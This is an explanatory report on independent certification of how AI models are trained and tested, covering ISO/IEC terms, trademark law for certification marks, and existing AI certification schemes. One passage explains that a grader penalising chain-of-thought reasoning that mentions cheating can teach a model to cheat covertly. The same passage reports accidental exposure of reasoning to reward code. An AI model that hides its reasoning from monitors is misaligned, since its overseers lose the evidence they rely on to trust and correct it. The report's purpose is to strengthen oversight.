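# Third-party attestation of how AI systems are trained and evaluated

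## What a third-party attestation is and who takes part in it

A third-party attestation is a statement that a product, process or organisation meets a set of written requirements, made by a body independent of the supplier after it reviews the evidence. Kosher and organic labels are everyday examples. Lawmakers, companies and research groups now want outsiders to attest in the same way to how a company trained or tested an artificial intelligence model.

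Third-party attestation exists because buyers cannot detect some qualities by inspecting or using a product. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before paying and learns within a year whether it wears well, but wearing it never shows her whether the cotton is organic. Organic and conventional cotton are the same cellulose, and washing and dyeing remove much of the residue that might have distinguished them. The rules for kosher beef cover how a slaughterer killed the animal, who inspected it and what else the kitchen's pans have held, and no laboratory can recover all of that from a steak. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers must rely on someone else's word about their quality both before and after the purchase.

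A trained AI model is a credence good in this sense. Its weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what data and feedback produced them. Its behaviour gives hints, but a badly trained model may still answer well when questioned. So the buyer depends on someone who watched the training or examined its records, preferably someone with no stake in the sale. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outsiders because they could have fewer conflicts of interest than internal reviewers and they bring perspectives and expertise that one company's staff may lack.

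### The parties

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international standard, defines the standard terms that certifiers and testing laboratories use across industries. It classifies assessment activities by who performs them. A first party provides, or is itself, the thing being assessed. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

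"Third party" is therefore narrower than "outsider". Under the standard, a consultant whom the provider hires and controls still performs a first-party activity. The standard includes regulators that enforce consumer-protection law among its examples of second parties, because they represent users.

Writers on AI often define "third-party" more loosely. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, include any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify. Who counts as a third party is already a practical question. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going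 rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, including freedom from conflicts of interest. A large consultancy can easily be independent of a client and still not be impartial, and the open letter's objection is about impartiality.

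There are three other roles. The scheme owner writes and maintains the rules of a certification scheme. The certifier reviews the evidence and issues the attestation. Relying parties, such as customers, insurers, regulators and courts, act on it.

### Attestation, certification, audit, evaluation

ISO/IEC defines attestation as issuing a statement, following a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. It is called declaration when a supplier does it for its own product and certification when a third party does it. Second-party attestation has no name of its own. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. An attestation statement conveys assurance, which ISO/IEC says is not, by itself, a contractual or legal guarantee.

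Audits and evaluations come before an attestation and supply its evidence. An auditor gathers relevant information and judges how far it shows that the requirements are met. Someone has to define those requirements before the audit begins. In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A result such as 63 per cent on a chemistry test can show conformity only once a criterion sets which scores are acceptable. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria that already existed. NTIA concluded that certification requires an independent evaluation first.

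Usage in the AI literature is less settled. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for checks on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that also examines the process. They borrow the distinction from business accounting, where they say an audit verifies a company's statements and records, while assurance examines how the company produces them. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an audit can also examine a process. This broader definition suits AI training better because the relying party cannot see the training process.

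"Attestation" has two further technical senses. In accountancy, a practitioner examines a statement that a company's management is responsible for, such as one about its security controls, and reports at a stated level of assurance whether the statement is correct. In computing, hardware attestation is a message that a chip signs with a secret key, containing a fingerprint of the software loaded on the machine, so that a remote computer can check what is running. This process involves no human judgement, and a valid signature shows which program ran but not whether the program was good.

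"Attestation" is also used for a developer's own statement. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides "formal attestation". In ISO/IEC terminology, that would be a declaration. If OpenAI declines to provide the attestation, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

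### How a company trains and tests a large model

Training starts with pretraining. The company collects an enormous amount of text and code, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but follows instructions poorly. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a far smaller set of chosen examples to teach it to answer questions, keep to a format and decline certain requests.

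In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error instead of from examples. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. People cannot score millions of attempts, so companies use automated graders, such as a script that runs the model's code against a set of checks or a second model that rates the answer. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, working through the problem in more or less ordinary language. Depending on how the company's engineers set up the software, the grader receives either the answer alone or the chain of thought as well.

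During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, and the company tests some of them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three developers and found that they typically schedule capability evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. A high score can therefore delay the company by months, so relying parties have reason to care who ran the test and how.

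A safety procedure can apply at any of these points. A company can filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, train refusals into the model during fine-tuning, restrict what graders see during reinforcement learning, test checkpoints, and put filters around the released product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "development" to cover design, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, and "deployment" to cover release to users or application to real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the same process into stages by who has access: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A safety review comes before a model advances to the next stage.

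The certifier has to state what an attestation covers. *RAI Certification*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists six things that someone might certify for responsible AI: a system, a component, a development process, a developer, an operator and a whole organisation. A relying party would learn very little about one training run from a certificate for good management across the organisation.

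### Two claims by an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer releases a model and makes two claims about its history. The first concerns training.

> Claim A: No automated grader saw this model's chain of thought at any point during reinforcement learning.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step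 reasoning.

Developers monitor the chain of thought for signs of bad conduct. If a grader used in reinforcement learning penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. This makes claim A hard to check from outside, because a breach could make the product look better by making its reasoning seem innocent.

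OpenAI's guideline describes what should happen, whereas claim A asserts that something did not happen. A developer can assert this in good faith and be wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects cases that Anthropic disclosed. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the code that scores each attempt. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Either error would make claim A false, since a single exposed episode is enough.

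The imaginary developer's other claim concerns testing.

> Claim B: We ran a hazardous-capability test with safeguards off on the checkpoint we released, using a scoring rule we had fixed in advance.

Each qualification in claim B rules out a way to get a reassuring result. If the company tests an earlier checkpoint, later training may add abilities that the test never measured. If it leaves the safeguards on, the model may score low because it refuses questions it could answer. If the scoring rule isn't fixed, the company can change it after seeing the results. For example, a model might get 63 of 100 questions right on a test with an alarm threshold of 60%. If the company then drops ten questions as ambiguous, and the model had answered all ten correctly, the score falls to 53 out of 90, or just under 59%, which is below the threshold. Some of the questions may really have been ambiguous,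 but nobody could tell from the final score.

To test a model with "safeguards off," a company can disable a filter outside the model without changing the weights, but it cannot disable refusals trained into the weights this way. One option is to train the model further. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on OpenAI's first framework, describes fine-tuning a model for dangerous capabilities and then testing it before and after mitigations. A fine-tuned copy is not strictly the released checkpoint, so the criteria for claim B would have to specify how close to it a copy must be.

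Both claims are about the past. ISO/IEC calls checking such claims verification, which means confirming by objective evidence that a statement about past events or results is true. Validation checks whether a claim about an intended future use is plausible. "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" would need validation, and a certifier could verify claim B in full without validating that statement. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it remains notoriously hard to construct evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure, so an honestly run test may still be a poor one.

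Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes organising outside assessment around a developer's specific claims. According to thezvi, Apollo's pilot with OpenAI will assess four claims, including that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. This claim is broader than claim A and harder to settle, because it requires a judgement about the effects of training as well as a record of what happened. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. A certification scheme goes further because it ends in a statement of conformity that the certifier must maintain and can withdraw.

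### From criteria to revocation

ISO/IEC places its terms in roughly the order in which the work happens. Applied to claim B, the chain runs as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Scheme owner | Defines "safeguards off", the tests that qualify and the deadline for fixing the scoring rule |
| Evidence | Developer supplies it; auditors or a testing laboratory examine it | Examiners compare the tested file with the released one, read the test logs and date the scoring rule |
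| Review and decision | Certifier | Considers whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, then concludes that the developer has or has not demonstrated conformity |
| Attestation and mark | Certifier issues the statement; the mark's owner permits use of the mark | The statement identifies the model version and the scope |
| Surveillance | Certifier | Repeats checks while the attestation is in force, for instance after the developer updates the model |
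| Suspension or revocation | The certifier that issued the statement | Restricts the statement for a time, or cancels it |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. A scheme owner writes the scheme's rules but does not have to operate the scheme, and it can be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself. The accreditation body is not in the table because it examines the certifier, not the model.

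The mark is the part that the public sees. It is usually a certification mark, a registered sign that its owner lets others use on goods or services that meet the owner's standard. It can also be a collective mark, which belongs to an association whose members use it. Marks are easy to copy, and CSIRO lists forgery as a drawback of AI certification, along with competing programmes that apply inconsistent standards and the possible lack of a trusted certification authority. A relying party who sees a mark on a model therefore needs a way to ask the certifier whether the statement exists, which version it covers and whether it is still in force.

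A relying party who learns that a certificate has been suspended or withdrawn also needs to know why. In ISO/IEC's examples, a certifier may withdraw a statement because the product no longer meets the requirements or because the client asked it to. It may suspend one for either of those reasons, or because it has temporarily stopped doing that kind of work. An insurer would treat a failed check on claim B very differently from a staffing problem at the certifier.

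## How certification marks and collective marks work in law

A developer that earns an attestation will want to show customers the symbol for it, and other developers may be tempted to copy that symbol. Trademark law lets the symbol's owner license it to developers that qualify and sue those that copy it.

An ordinary trademark identifies the company behind the goods. Its owner can license it, letting another company use the mark on agreed terms, as when a soft-drink brand lets a local bottler fill and label the bottles. Buyers still trust the mark even though its owner no longer makes the goods, so US law expects the owner to control their quality. An owner who licenses a mark without controlling quality can lose the mark, as Jeanne Fromer (2017) explains in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*.

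The owner of a certification mark never puts it on its own goods, so the mark depends entirely on licensing. For example, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US company that writes safety standards and tests products against them, owns the UL symbol, but manufacturers apply it to their fire extinguishers and band saws.

### The US definition and the four grounds for cancellation

The Lanham Act of 1946 is the US trademark statute. Its section 45 (*15 U.S.C. § 1127*) defines a certification mark as a word, name, symbol or device that someone other than its owner uses, or that the owner genuinely intends others to use, to certify something about that person's goods or services. The things it may certify include regional or other origin, material, mode of manufacture, quality, accuracy and "other characteristics". Claim A, about graders and the chain of thought, fits most naturally under mode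 of manufacture because it describes how the developer made the model.

A small organization can own a certification or collective mark. Section 4 of the Lanham Act lets persons, nations, states and municipalities register one if they exercise "legitimate control" over its use, even if they have no industrial or commercial establishment. The applicant must file a copy of the standards it uses to decide who may use the mark.

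Registration brings duties. Under section 14(5), as the U.S. Code sets it out, a challenger may seek cancellation of a certification mark at any time on any of four grounds:

- **Control.** The owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately control it.
- **Competing.** The owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark.
- **Other purposes.** The owner permits people to use the mark for purposes other than certifying.
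- **Discrimination.** The owner discriminates by refusing to certify, or to go on certifying, goods or services that maintain the standards.

The ban on competing exists because an owner that sold the same goods as its applicants could refuse to certify them to protect its own sales. The ban on using the mark for purposes other than certification stops an owner from also using it as a brand. The ban on discrimination changes the economics of the mark most. An ordinary trademark owner can generally refuse to license its mark for any reason, but the owner of a certification mark must certify everyone who meets the standard. Fromer likens this to compulsory licensing.

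Under the same part of the U.S. Code, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, may apply for cancellation on these grounds, as well as aggrieved companies, and it pays no fee. The mark's owner may still advertise its certification programme and the goods that meet its standards.

### How much control an owner must exercise

The statute requires control but does not define it. The leading decision is *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (1990), from the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Midwest made plastic fittings for the pipes that encase electrical wiring. It used the UL mark under licence, but asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US Patent and Trademark Office, to cancel two of UL's registrations. The board refused, and the court upheld the refusal.

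Midwest offered evidence that UL had lost control of its mark. Some pipe elbows carrying the mark had failed impact tests run by Midwest's expert, and a competitor, National Pipe, had sold pipe with counterfeit UL marks. The court said that "control" cannot mean absolute control, which would be impracticable if not impossible. The owner must take reasonable steps, under all the circumstances, to prevent the public from being misled, and the challenger must prove that the owner did not.

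UL's steps were extensive. In 1987 about 500 UL inspectors made some 438,000 inspections in 38,900 factories, or about eleven per factory. UL issued over nine billion labels that year, more than 20,000 for each inspection. If an inspector found that products did not meet UL's requirements, the manufacturer could not ship them until it had fixed the problem, although inspectors could allow minor variations that did not affect safety. After the counterfeiting, UL's own staff inspected all of National's pipe, although the registrations called only for representative samples. The impact tests were weak evidence because Midwest had not allowed for age and sunlight, which make the plastic brittle, and UL's standard for elbows did not require impact tests anyway.

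Midwest also argued that UL was not certifying anything, because under UL's licence the mark on each fitting was the manufacturer's own declaration that the fitting complied. The court replied that who applies a mark is a separate question from what the mark is for. UL's registrations stated only that representative samples conformed to its standards, and nobody had used the marks for anything else. In ISO/IEC's terminology, UL certified the samples and the manufacturer made a first-party declaration about each item.

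The court applied the statute as it stood before amendments took effect in 1989, but the control clause it quoted has the same wording today. So a certifier of AI training that inspects diligently and responds quickly to failures should be able to keep its registration even if some marked models do not comply. This protection is limited, because UL had promised something about samples, whereas claim A covers every episode of a training run. A certifier could exercise reasonable control over its mark and still issue a false statement about a particular model. The court also expressly left aside whether UL might be liable for defective products.

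At the other extreme, Fromer describes a MADE IN USA certification whose owner gave it to businesses without checking where they made their goods, a practice that isn't "reasonable" under any reading of the term.

### The European rules

The European Union's (2017) trade mark regulation provides for an EU certification mark with a similar purpose. The mark distinguishes goods or services that its owner certifies for material, mode of manufacture, performance of services, quality, accuracy or other characteristics from those the owner does not certify. The main difference in subject matter from a US mark is that an EU certification mark cannot certify geographical origin. The Idaho Potato Commission can own a US certification mark for potatoes grown in Idaho, but an EU certification mark could not certify that a company had trained its model in Europe. National certification marks may cover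 origin, since *Directive (EU) 2015/2436* (2015) allows member states to accept place names as such marks.

The EU bar on competing owners is also wider than the US one, which concerns goods that carry the mark. In the EU, the owner may not run a business that supplies goods or services "of the kind certified". A developer that certified only its rivals' models might therefore survive a challenge under the US wording, but it could not own an EU mark. It could not buy one later either, because the owner may transfer the mark only to someone who also meets this condition.

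The EU requires much more documentation. Within two months of applying, the applicant must file regulations governing use, which specify who may use the mark, what characteristics it certifies, how the certifying body tests them and supervises use, and what sanctions follow misuse. *Regulations of Use (RoU)*, a checklist from EUIPO, the office that registers EU marks, adds that the regulations should cover the methods and frequency of testing, the testers' qualifications and the events that trigger extra checks. The owner may use outside specialists for the testing, and random or sample checks are enough. Authorisation to use the mark must be based on objective criteria, because EUIPO treats unjustified discrimination between applicants as a matter of public policy.

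Many early applicants had trouble meeting these requirements. According to Fieldfisher's *EU certification marks*, EUIPO had received 172 applications by 22 February 2019, raised deficiency objections to 100 of them and registered 15. Some of the other 157 were presumably still in progress.

After registration, the owner can lose the mark by entering the business it certifies, by failing to take reasonable steps against misuse, or by using the mark in a way that becomes liable to mislead the public. The reasonable-steps test closely resembles the one in *Midwest*. Unlike the US grounds, these do not include discrimination. An owner whose filed criteria discriminate risks having the mark refused or declared invalid, but a developer that meets fair criteria and is unfairly rejected would have to seek a remedy elsewhere, perhaps under competition law.

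### Collective marks

Section 45 of the U.S. Lanham Act defines a collective mark as a trademark or service mark used by the members of a cooperative, association or other organisation. The term includes signs that only indicate membership. An EU collective mark distinguishes the goods or services of an association's members from those of other businesses.

The regulations for a certification mark have to explain how the certified quality is assessed, while those for a collective mark have to explain how a business becomes a member, according to Mondaq's *Choosing the Right Kind of Mark*. EU law requires a collective mark's regulations to set out conditions of use only "where they exist", so a collective mark can mean simply that a company is a member.

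An association of AI developers could register a collective mark, make claim A a condition of use, and leave its members to police one another. One advantage is that the members' engineers know how a reinforcement learning system passes data to its graders, and would know where to look for a leak. Each member also has a stake in the others' honesty, because customers would trust the mark less on everyone's products if one member cheated. A further advantage is that EU law gives authorised users of a collective mark a licensee's rights in infringement actions, whereas only the owner of a certification mark, or someone the owner specifically authorises, may sue for its infringement.

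The weakness of a collective mark is that the companies being examined choose the examiner and write the rules. A developer that expects to need leniency later has a reason to be lenient with other members now. Members may also use the mark against newcomers, because an association generally does not have to let outsiders use it. Antitrust law sets some limits. Fromer recounts a US Supreme Court case in which a maker of gas burners accused the American Gas Association of withholding its safety seal based on tests that were not objective and that the maker's competitors had influenced. The Court ruled that the association and some of its members could be liable under the Sherman Act.

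A certification mark separates the certifier from the businesses it certifies more firmly than a collective mark does, but in the US a trade association can still certify its own members' products. The ban on competing applies only to the mark's owner, and the association is legally distinct from its members. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) owned certification marks for film ratings and rated the films of its members, which at the time of Fromer's article were the six major Hollywood studios. An association of AI developers might try the same arrangement, though it might meet more resistance in Europe, where EUIPO lists the applicant's lack of neutrality among its grounds for refusal.

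For claim A, the certification mark seems the better choice because customers cannot independently tell when members are being lenient with each other. A collective mark might still be useful where developers want to agree on a common practice before any outside body has the staff to check it.

### Vague standards and excluded rivals

A certification mark's owner can still act unfairly even if it does not trade in the goods or services it certifies. Fromer argues that certification marks can harm consumers and competition as much as collective marks can. Certifiers earn fees from the businesses they judge, and large and long-standing clients usually bring in the most money, so certifiers have a reason to favour those clients. US law leaves them plenty of room to do so. The Patent and Trademark Office requires a copy of the standard but does not specify how detailed it must be. An owner can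 submit a vague standard and interpret it differently for different applicants, or publish a precise one and then change it.

Her example of interpretation is Jezebel, a Manhattan restaurant. In 2012 the Orthodox Union, the largest US kosher certifier, refused to certify it unless it changed its name, which belonged to a wicked queen in the Bible. The certifier had no complaint about the food. Under its registered standard, its mark certified only that its rabbinical supervisors had overseen production and services. The restaurant became JSoho and closed within a year, although it had also changed chefs and received mixed reviews.

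The SWISS MADE mark for watches illustrates the other method. Its owner had required Swiss components to make up at least 50 per cent of the value of a watch's movement. The threshold then rose to 60 per cent, though some Swiss companies had wanted 80 per cent. Smaller watchmakers that relied on cheaper foreign parts suspected that larger ones wanted to drive them out of the market. When a manufacturer challenged other parts of the standard in 2012, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board said that a mark's validity does not depend on whether the board or anyone else likes the standards. The owner only has to offer the mark to everyone who meets them, so the discrimination ground does little to protect a producer who no longer qualifies because the owner has changed the standard.

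The best measured evidence on whether mark owners bend their standards comes from film ratings. David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson, whose study Fromer cites, compared MPAA ratings with those of Kids-in-Mind, a website with no financial ties to producers. Among films with middling amounts of sex, violence and profanity, those from major studios were 24.2% less likely to receive the restrictive R rating than those from independents. The gap shrank to 7.1% after the researchers corrected for the independents' preference for controversial material. Fromer acknowledges that the major studios may simply argue their cases better, and she calls her examples inconclusive. They show that owners have the opportunity and the motive to bend a standard, but how often they do so is still unknown.

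Jonathan Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* offers two possible answers to Fromer. The first is the size and long life of private certifiers such as UL, which dates from 1894 and in 2009 authorised its mark on 20 billion items from over 66,000 manufacturers. Barnett also argues, in Fromer's account, that certifiers choose the non-profit form to avoid becoming beholden to those who pay them. Fromer replies that a non-profit still wants revenue for its other work. Kosher certification, for example, supplies 90% of the Orthodox Union's funding. A certifier's long life is also ambiguous evidence, because it may have survived by being honest or because rivals could not build a reputation to match it.

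Another answer is that flexibility can serve consumers. Diners who keep kosher may well care about a restaurant's name. Fromer accepts this and uses the US government's organic label to show how rigid rules can go wrong. Officials took more than a decade to settle the detailed standard, and critics soon complained that it was out of date. She would rather regulate procedure, by making mark owners publish their tests in more detail, invite comments before changing them, give reasons for decisions, hear appeals and submit to random government audits.

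Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Lanham Act's restrictions are too tight for state governments, which have to keep updating their standards. Rubin agrees that the restrictions help hold certifiers to their own standards. The state of Alaska licenses an ALASKA GROWN mark but refuses it to cannabis because officials fear losing federal funds, even though every legal plant is grown, harvested and sold in the state. On the face of the statute, that appears to be a discriminatory refusal. The two articles can be reconciled, because US law requires certifiers to apply a standard evenly but leaves private owners largely free to word and revise it.

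EU law already includes some of what Fromer proposes. The owner of a certification mark must describe its testing in the mark's regulations. Amendments to the regulations take effect only once they are entered in the register, and third parties may submit written observations on them. But EUIPO lets owners describe the certified characteristics in general terms and link to a website for the technical details, so the regulations could still be somewhat vague.

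Many terms in AI training are ambiguous enough that a certifier could interpret them differently for different applicants. Suppose a program discards training episodes in which the chain of thought looks suspicious, but never assigns a score. A certifier might decide that this program is not a "grader" when the certifier's largest client uses it, but is one when a start-up does. Setting a written definition before either company applies would make this much harder.

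### Drafting a mark for claim A

A workable mark would need clauses along these lines.

| Clause | Draft for claim A | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A body that does not train, supply or promote AI models | The owner begins reselling a marked model |
| Statement | The certifier examined the records of every reinforcement learning run for the named version and found that no automated grader received its chain of thought | The developer displays the mark as proof that the model is safe |
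| Authorised users | Any developer whose model meets the published criteria | The owner rejects a qualifying competitor of its largest client |
| Access | The developer opens its training code, grader inputs and logs to the certifier, and reports any error it later finds | The developer leaves out one run, or finds an exposure and keeps quiet |
| Scope | One model version, which the certifier lists in a public register | The developer puts the mark on an updated version |
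| Sanctions | The developer corrects the problem or removes the mark; the certifier may suspend or withdraw permission | The mark stays on the product page after withdrawal |

The statement in the second row is weaker than claim A because it covers only what the certifier examined and found, much as UL's registrations referred to representative samples. An owner could register the absolute version, but a single missed episode would then make the mark false on that model. The weaker wording is honest only if the developer's advertising keeps to it, so the licence should require the developer to reproduce the statement next to the symbol.

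Much of the rest can follow UL's agreement with manufacturers, which gave inspectors access to the factory, required the manufacturer to run its own testing programme, and obliged it to fix non-complying products or remove the mark from them. Manufacturers also had to order their labels through UL from an authorised printer. A digital badge would need a link to the certifier's register in place of this control.

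EUIPO also wants applicants' regulations to describe the characteristics of a service, not those of the company that provides it. Customers who reach a model only over the internet are arguably buying a service, so the regulations should describe how the developer made the model behind that service, rather than say that the developer trains its models carefully.

A case about butane canisters provides a precedent for the scope clause. UL certifies each model of gas canister separately. In January 2017, the importer ICCS brought nearly 60,000 "Premium" canisters bearing the UL mark into the United States, although UL had not certified that model. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that in 2020 the Federal Circuit affirmed a ruling against ICCS over misuse of the mark. A developer that moved the badge from one model version to the next without asking the certifier would make the same mistake.

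According to Mondaq's *Keeping Promises*, a US owner can seek an injunction, damages and the seizure of counterfeit goods when a developer or an outsider misuses the mark. The owner should not count on rivals to enforce it. TMCA's *Competitor's Claim of False Advertising Through Use of Certification Mark Dismissed* describes a failed false-advertising claim by one maker of electrical switches against another, both of which used the UL mark.

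Cancelling a mark's registration because its owner broke the rules weakens the mark for every licensee, including those that complied, whereas withdrawing one developer's permission affects only that developer. Cancellation is also a poor remedy for a developer the owner has wrongly refused, because it does not get that developer certified.

### Labels without a certifier

A company can avoid most of these duties by registering its own badge as an ordinary trademark instead of a certification mark, then awarding it to its own products. Trademark law offers only partial protection against this. In *Certification rights and green labelling*, a presentation for EUIPO, O'Neill explains that the office checks applications for obvious contradictions and that a mark can lose its registration if its use becomes misleading. But the EU's rules against greenwashing do not meet the office's threshold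 for refusing a mark on public policy grounds.

*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) restricts who may issue sustainability labels in the EU. Traders may display such a label only if it is based on a certification scheme or comes from a public authority. Member states had until 27 March 2026 to adopt national rules, which have applied since 27 September 2026. According to a European Union summary, an independent third party must oversee the certification process, so an association that only polices its own members would apparently not qualify. The European Outdoor Group, a trade body, notes that labels from public authorities outside the EU must also meet the requirements for certification schemes.

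The directive regulates the display of a label, whether or not anyone has registered it as a mark, so a company cannot avoid the rules by registering a self-awarded leaf or green tick as an ordinary trademark. The directive probably does not cover a badge about a model's chain of thought, because such a badge makes no environmental claim. A developer that sells in the EU could still award itself one, subject to the general rules against misleading marks and advertising.

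## What the certificate claims and how the claim is made testable

OpenAI claimed in its documentation for GPT-5 that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". A revised version of *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on verifying claims about training, uses this as an example of a claim that outsiders typically have to accept on the company's reputation, because they can see neither the data nor the code. Even a certifier with complete access could not test the claim, because OpenAI did not say how much filtering counts as rigorous. A testable claim must specify what it is about and what would make it false.

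### The objects of certification

A certifier could examine a company's management system, a single training run, one version of a model, one evaluation or a finished product. Readers can easily mistake a certificate that covers one of these for one that covers the rest.

A management system is the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its work. The main management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set objectives for its AI work, assess the risks and choose controls. Auditors check whether the organisation has such a system and follows it. They work from samples of records, so they may never open the logs of a particular training run.

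Defined.ai, which sells training data, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a press release, *Defined.ai Awarded ISO 42001 Certification, Strengthening Leadership in Responsible AI Data* (2026). The certificate gives customers some reason to think the company manages its data work in an orderly way, but it doesn't show whether the speakers in a particular batch of recordings agreed to the use of their voices.

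One model version usually descends from several training runs. A developer might pretrain a model once, fine-tune it twice and put it through four reinforcement learning runs, saving hundreds of checkpoints. If a grader read the chain of thought in the third reinforcement learning run, the weights carry the effects into the fourth, and a certifier who examines only the fourth will find nothing wrong. An evaluation is even narrower than a run because it covers one test of one checkpoint. Two models can both score 40 per cent on a chemistry test even if a grader saw only one model's reasoning throughout training.

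A finished product may contain several models, along with filters, search tools and written instructions. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator built from three models, which may have been trained on different data. Tests of the whole product show how it behaves, but not how its models were trained. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories for one certificate. Those tests are useful to a bank that worries about callers tricking the agent, but a voice actor can't use them to find out whether ElevenLabs trained on her recordings.

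### What existing schemes examine

According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while assessors use UL 3115 to judge whether a specific AI-based product is safe for its intended use. UL Solutions also sells a separate service that verifies marketing claims about algorithm reproducibility, data privacy and model transparency. That service is closer in form to what claim A needs, because the assessor starts from one specific claim and checks whether it is accurate.

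The testing company Nemko offers a mark for products that contain AI. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* promises "independent verification" that a client's systems meet the highest standards of safety, and lists accuracy and robustness among the criteria. Further down, it says that the mark mainly covers the development process and does not currently include direct tests of the model for bias, accuracy or explainability. Both statements can be true if Nemko's assessors examine the client's procedures for achieving accuracy, but a shopper who saw only the mark would probably assume that someone had measured the product's accuracy. The mark lasts two years, with a surveillance audit each year.

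AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Early adopters include UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, according to LRQA, a certification company. AIUC tests the agent, while accredited auditors such as the British standards body BSI examine the client's policies and controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this as adversarial testing combined with structured audit.

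In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.

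Two other schemes come from membership bodies. IEEE, an association of engineers, runs CertifAIEd, whose assessors examine AI systems for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, licenses a Human Authored mark for books whose text was written by a person, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling checks. Like claim A, the mark concerns something that did not happen during production.

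| Scheme | Object | What the assessor examines | What the scheme leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records | Whether a given model or training run meets a technical requirement |
| UL 3115 | An AI-based product | Safety measures for the intended use, including data handling, robustness and oversight | Management across the organisation; the accuracy of individual marketing claims |
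| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that the vendor selects | Policies and controls, plus adversarial tests every quarter | For the most part, how a developer trained the underlying model |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI system | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Tests for hazardous capabilities |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | The development process behind a product | Risk management, documentation and data governance | Direct tests of the model |
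| Fairly Trained | The training data of a model or product | Written answers about data sources, licences and internal processes | The training system itself; the model's behaviour |
| Human Authored | The text of a book | The author's own declaration | Independent evidence of how the author wrote it |

Those who rely on a mark may also be unable to see the findings behind it. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that certifies labour practices in AI supply chains, keeps its audit reports confidential unless the company chooses to publish them.

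### Fairly Trained, a working mark for a training process

The non-profit Fairly Trained is the closest existing precedent for claim A, because it certifies how a developer made a model rather than how the model behaves. The computer scientist Ed Newton-Rex founded it after he resigned from the image-generation company Stability AI in November 2023 over its use of copyrighted work without permission.

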